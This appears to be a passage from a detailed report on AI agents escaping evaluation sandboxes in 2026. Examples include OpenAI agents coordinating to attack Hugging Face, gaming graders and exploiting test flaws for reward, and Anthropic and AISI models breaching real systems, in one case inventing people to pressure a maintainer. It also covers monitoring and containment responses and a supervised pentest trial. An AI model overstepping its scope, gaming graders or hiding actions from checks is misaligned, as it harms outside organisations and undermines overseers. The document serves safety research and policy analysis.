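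Some agents made an even weaker guess, that Hugging Face might host part of the evaluation. Wijk and colleagues could not determine why they thought so, and the agents assigned to look for a connection found none.

If the agents had known how OpenAI's grader worked, they would have had much less reason to attack anyone. A better understanding of the interface would have made them less dangerous in this case, but they would probably still have cheated by gaming the grader, and OpenAI would have recorded inflated scores.

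### Impossible tasks and persistent models

OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to the tasks. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness. If that is right for the set OpenAI used, at least about 70 of the impossible tasks had received a correct flag at some point, and OpenAI may have counted unintended solutions as successes in some of its earlier results.

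A second factor was persistence. OpenAI had trained the research model to keep working for a long time, and its agents rarely gave up. Agents that could do more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. Giving a model a large reasoning budget to see what it can do may therefore also make it more likely to leave its task.

OpenAI also found that environment probing increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. The term covers searching for hidden files or grading code, inspecting system settings and testing the limits of the tools provided. Training sometimes rewarded this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden copy and observing the outputs. It exploited a flaw in the test set-up to reach the hidden copy, submitted that copy as its own work and received the reward.

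That task is the same kind of test as the black-box experiments on programs and circuits. A grader that compares only the finished product cannot distinguish an agent that inferred a system's rules from one that stole the answer. Test developers have to keep the hidden system out of the agent's reach and check how the agent got its result.

OpenAI's own timeline shows that agents left messages for one another in May, reached the internet later that month and took control of the package manager in June. This behaviour led to the attack on another company's production systems. Although the attack itself was new, the earlier events make it hard to fully accept OpenAI's description of the incident as an outlier that resulted from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Wijk and colleagues also mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards.

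Most of the agents knew that Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Yet over 90% of the agents already established on the board joined the attack, though a few refused. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

### What OpenAI changed

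OpenAI shut down the research model and removed the package manager from the affected research environment. OpenAI now assumes that any single part of its new design may fail, so high-risk code has to run in a virtual machine, with separate network restrictions around the machine and around the wider system. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach. It also plans to have its own models test these barriers continually, which is a sensible response to agents that find gaps by trying many requests.

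OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It now requires automated monitoring of the reasoning of all tool-using agents in training and evaluation whose models are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

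OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But the company had improved those monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how they would handle a different one. The monitors also depend on agents writing down their plans openly. These agents did so, apparently because they assumed that the grader would not read their reasoning.

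The agents ran without the filters that block dangerous cyber work and without the usual instructions to stay within bounds, which limits what the incident shows about products on sale. In preliminary tests, adding OpenAI's production instructions and agent software reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. But laboratories often remove safeguards to measure what a model can do, so a sandbox has to contain models that run without them. The researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) don't think better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents. Cotra told Axios that the agents kept coordinating even after they found the answers.

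### The dispute over the investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI limited them to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read came from the last week of that period. They could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how agents later attacked the company's own systems. They also could not run the research model, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers too. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

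The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* stresses that such a review is not a comprehensive investigation of root causes, a point METR itself had made. METR has separately called for independent investigations of that kind. A Common Dreams article on calls for a deeper inquiry argues that companies such as OpenAI can't be trusted to be open about these incidents. It also describes the agents as hiding their behaviour from OpenAI's staff, but Wijk and colleagues found little evidence of that, since nearly all the concealment they saw was aimed at the imagined grader or at automated security checks.

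The researchers defend the exercise as an excellent precedent. They took no payment, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. On their second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated to cover roughly 30% of the relevant activity. By the third they had about 1,300, covering a little over 90%. But they acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and editing decisions.

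Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of them. The work used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports the researchers' warning that relying on the model could weaken the investigation. The model made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. The researchers did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have.

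At least 96 transcripts also contained tool results that agents had faked, apparently as small tests. But OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two statements may refer to different records, but neither report clarifies this. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. Without it, outsiders can't judge how far the wording encouraged the mistaken view of the grader.

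Platformer notes that OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail or admit outside researchers. The company also had no duty to report the attack under a new Californian law on frontier AI, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Under that law, at least, a developer could keep a similar incident quiet unless the victim noticed it, as Hugging Face did.

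## Agents tested on live networks

A simulated network keeps an agent's mistakes from affecting outsiders, as long as it isn't connected to their systems. But it also leaves out much of what makes real networks hard to attack. A live network has defenders, forgotten machines and undocumented software. People also depend on it, so every probe may affect someone who never agreed to a test.

There is some evidence that the realism missing from capture-the-flag puzzles matters. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's GPT-5 with two kinds of agent software, their own ARTEMIS and the older CyAgent. On a set of puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a gap the researchers attribute to chance. On a real university network, it scored 53.2 points with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent.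 Each combination had only one live run, but nothing in the puzzle scores suggested such a large difference.

### When the probe does the damage

Even mild network probes have disrupted industrial equipment. David Duggan's 2005 report for Sandia National Laboratories, *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems*, describes two accidents with ping sweeps, which send a message to each address on a network to see whether a device replies. During one sweep, a nine-foot robotic arm that had been on standby swung through 180 degrees. Another sweep, meant to list the machines in a chip factory, froze a production system and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. In a third case, consultants testing a gas utility's office network strayed into the control system connected to it. The control system locked up, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

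These accidents are more than twenty years old, and newer equipment is probably sturdier. But plants often keep their machines for decades, and protocol inference can require millions of messages, many of them much stranger than a ping. A tester can't leave out the dangerous ones without already knowing much of the protocol.

Office networks tolerate more testing, but Lin and colleagues warn that a large scan can still degrade important services, much as a deliberate flood of traffic would, and that other routine tests can alter or delete data.

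### A supervised trial at a university

Lin and colleagues compared ten security professionals with several AI agents on the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 machines, including embedded devices, and each participant received an account with a student's permissions. Each professional received $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours. One of the agents, ARTEMIS, ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

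In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns work to sub-agents, as many as eight at a time in this trial, and a separate component rechecks findings before submission. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mixture of models as supervisors and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents.

The university's disclosure policy gave testers legal protection and forbade seriously disruptive actions. Participants could test only the listed parts of the network, which excluded the university's other systems and its outside suppliers. A researcher watched each agent throughout and could stop it by ending its process, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. A member of the university's IT staff also watched the network's logs. The researchers saw no agent leave the permitted area or do anything unsafe. Every weakness found had a fix before the paper was published.

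Participants earned points based on the difficulty and severity of the weaknesses they found. The table shows the highest- and lowest-scoring professionals alongside the agents that submitted anything.

| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
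| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. It cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional tester, while the GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour. Two other systems, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task. The same underlying models did not refuse when run in ARTEMIS, so the refusals evidently depended on the software and instructions around the model.

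Seven of ARTEMIS's 22 submissions were false positives, compared with two of the professionals' 71. One kind of false positive came from misreading a server's reply. ARTEMIS tried default passwords, received the web's standard code for a successful request, and reported that it had logged in. The code meant only that the server had handled the request, and the server had sent ARTEMIS back to the login page. A person looking at the page would have seen at once that the login had failed.

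Working without a browser window also helped ARTEMIS once. It broke into an old server whose pages modern browsers refuse to load because its encryption is outdated. The professionals gave up on that server. But ARTEMIS missed a more serious weakness that eight of the ten professionals found through a graphical interface.

The IT staff knew about the trial and approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked, which made it less realistic. The trial was also shorter than professional tests, which usually last one to two weeks, and the models it used are now well out of date. The weaknesses that the paper describes were in familiar kinds of web, email and server-management software, so the trial provides little evidence about undocumented protocols.

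The result is better evidence that a live test can be run without harm when a trained person watches every agent. Such supervision would be hard to repeat with the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched in July 2026.

### Simulations with an open connection

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in evaluations that the same outside partner had built. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

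One model could not reach its fictional target and scanned roughly 9,000 real ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Scanning is an ordinary first step in a simulation, where it harms nobody. The model later stopped of its own accord because, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out*, it had recognised that a system it had compromised was unrelated to the exercise.

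Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the search left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company discovered the fourth incident in August, seven months after it happened, while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. The Decoder reports that in July the company blamed errors in infrastructure and operations, argued that the models had reasonably mistaken the real systems for simulated ones, and suggested that a clear statement of what was in scope might have prevented what happened. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes a later statement in which Anthropic also faulted the models for motivated reasoning and for being willing to do harm to complete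 a narrow task.

AISI's experience supports the later explanation. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in July 2026, in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, which is too many to treat as an isolated event.

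In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The behaviour lasted from 25 to 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the evaluation.

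Some of the tasks were faulty, as in the OpenAI incident. In several runs, an error in the instructions made it appear that the agent could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently decided its targets were simulated people and gave invalid reasons for this. Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problem was particularly marked in Mythos 5.

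This makes the choice between simulated and live testing harder. An evaluator who connects a simulation to real systems can't count on the agent to notice the difference between simulated and real systems or to act on it. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that evaluators should treat bad behaviour in purely simulated tests as important evidence, even if the model's reasoning includes a statement that nothing is real.

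### Harm from ordinary tasks

Agents have also taken unintended actions on live systems during tasks unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of case. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It notified the agencies and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

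A valid message can still be harmful. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

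Web forms are among the best-documented interfaces because each field has a label, and Claude had no trouble with the format. It failed to treat submitting the form as a real action that would reach a reader, and better protocol inference would not have prevented that mistake.

Agents from OpenAI went further. For *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, published by the AI research organisation Transluce, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the public records of urlquery.net, a service that checks web addresses for security threats. They found tens of thousands of requests that apparently came from AI agents using the service to get around limits on their internet access. Most of the activity looks like agents collecting statistics to answer research questions.

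On three occasions, agents that had failed to get the data by normal means tried to break into the site that held it:

| Date in 2026 | Target | Link to OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| 25–26 May | University of New Mexico's digital library | Less firm |
| 28 May | Data USA, a public statistics site | Direct link to a group OpenAI has confirmed as its own |
| 20–21 June | Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Direct link to the same group |

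The direct links are circumstantial because they rest on shared targets, tactics and timing, but OpenAI's confirmation that the group was its own makes them fairly strong. The attempts were small, and Cable and colleagues saw no sign that any succeeded. They caution that the public records are incomplete, so agents could have succeeded by a route the records don't cover.

On the day Cable and colleagues published, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues think those intrusions probably overlap with the incident they found. If so, the agents may have got further than the public records suggest.

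The records also show similar agent activity from 6 March, about two months before the earliest previously reported, and contain weaker evidence of it from November 2025. Agents seem to have become more aggressive over that period. Cable and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this in training, but say their data doesn't prove it.

### What safeguards cost in realism

Permission from the network's owner is the most basic safeguard, and it usually means that the defenders know about the test. As the university trial showed, they may then allow activity they would otherwise block, in which case the test can't measure how soon they would catch a real intruder. Permission also covers only the systems the owner controls, and an agent with open internet access can reach many others whose owners haven't agreed to the test.

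Scope limits are meant to deal with this, and written ones barely reduce a test's realism. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because that seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well. A clear instruction would probably help, but it isn't enough, since most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had identified the company as outside their task. In its follow-up to the July incident, AISI (2026) says the test environment has to prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

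Technical limits are more reliable but make tests less realistic. Real attackers look things up and download tools, so an agent without internet access may appear less capable than it is. AISI is building detailed network controls into its ranges to keep some realism, and it now requires a reason for granting internet access. Allowing a few approved services is a sensible compromise, and OpenAI's package manager was meant to be one, but each service gives agents another interface to explore.

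Rate limits protect fragile equipment and shared services. Their main drawback is that they make tests of protocol inference much longer. At one message a second, the traffic that DynPRE generated in about four hours would take about 46 days. The limits make a test less realistic, but by less than this delay suggests, because a careful attacker would also go slowly to avoid notice.

Supervision has to be immediate to be much use, because an agent can scan thousands of machines before anyone reads its transcript. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic classifier that checks for unexpected internet access and for attempts to escape a test environment or probe it aggressively. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This suits most evaluations, but in a test of protocol inference, aggressive probing may be what the evaluator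 wants to measure. The classifier would then have to distinguish probing the target from probing the boundaries of the test environment. If it blocks too readily, it will end some legitimate runs early and make the agent look less capable than it is.

Telling affected parties after a test doesn't make it less realistic, but developers have to discover the incident first. The Philadelphia police and the victim of Anthropic's fourth break-in both waited months to be told.

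Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own evaluations. Both have since resumed with more controls, according to eSecurity Planet.

Testing the real device in an isolated laboratory is probably the best compromise for undocumented interfaces. A simulation can reproduce an interface faithfully only if its builder has the original software or already knows the rules. An isolated device keeps its real behaviour, including its faults, and a bad probe can damage only the tester's own equipment. Luo and colleagues tested consumer devices for DynPRE, and Booz Allen used an isolated industrial laboratory. Such a test leaves out the surrounding network, with its users and defenders, and it isn't possible for a remote service that exists only on its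 owner's servers.

### The dispute over EU law

The European Commission is considering whether the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke the EU's AI Act. Its AI Office has had the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. In October, the office asked both companies for information on security, external evaluation and monitoring, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

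Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

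The Act may not apply, because it exempts research and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases. Bloomberg's sources argued that it could, because the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Act's wording partly supports each side. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which seems to cover the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks that may come from developing, selling or using them. It would be odd if that duty did not cover what happens in a developer's own tests.

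Article 2(8) also states that its exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Neither company had planned such a test, although an agent that has broken into another company's servers is plainly acting in the real world. If the Commission or the courts read the definition narrowly, a developer that openly arranged a supervised trial on a network whose owner had consented could face more legal duties than one whose agent escaped its sandbox.
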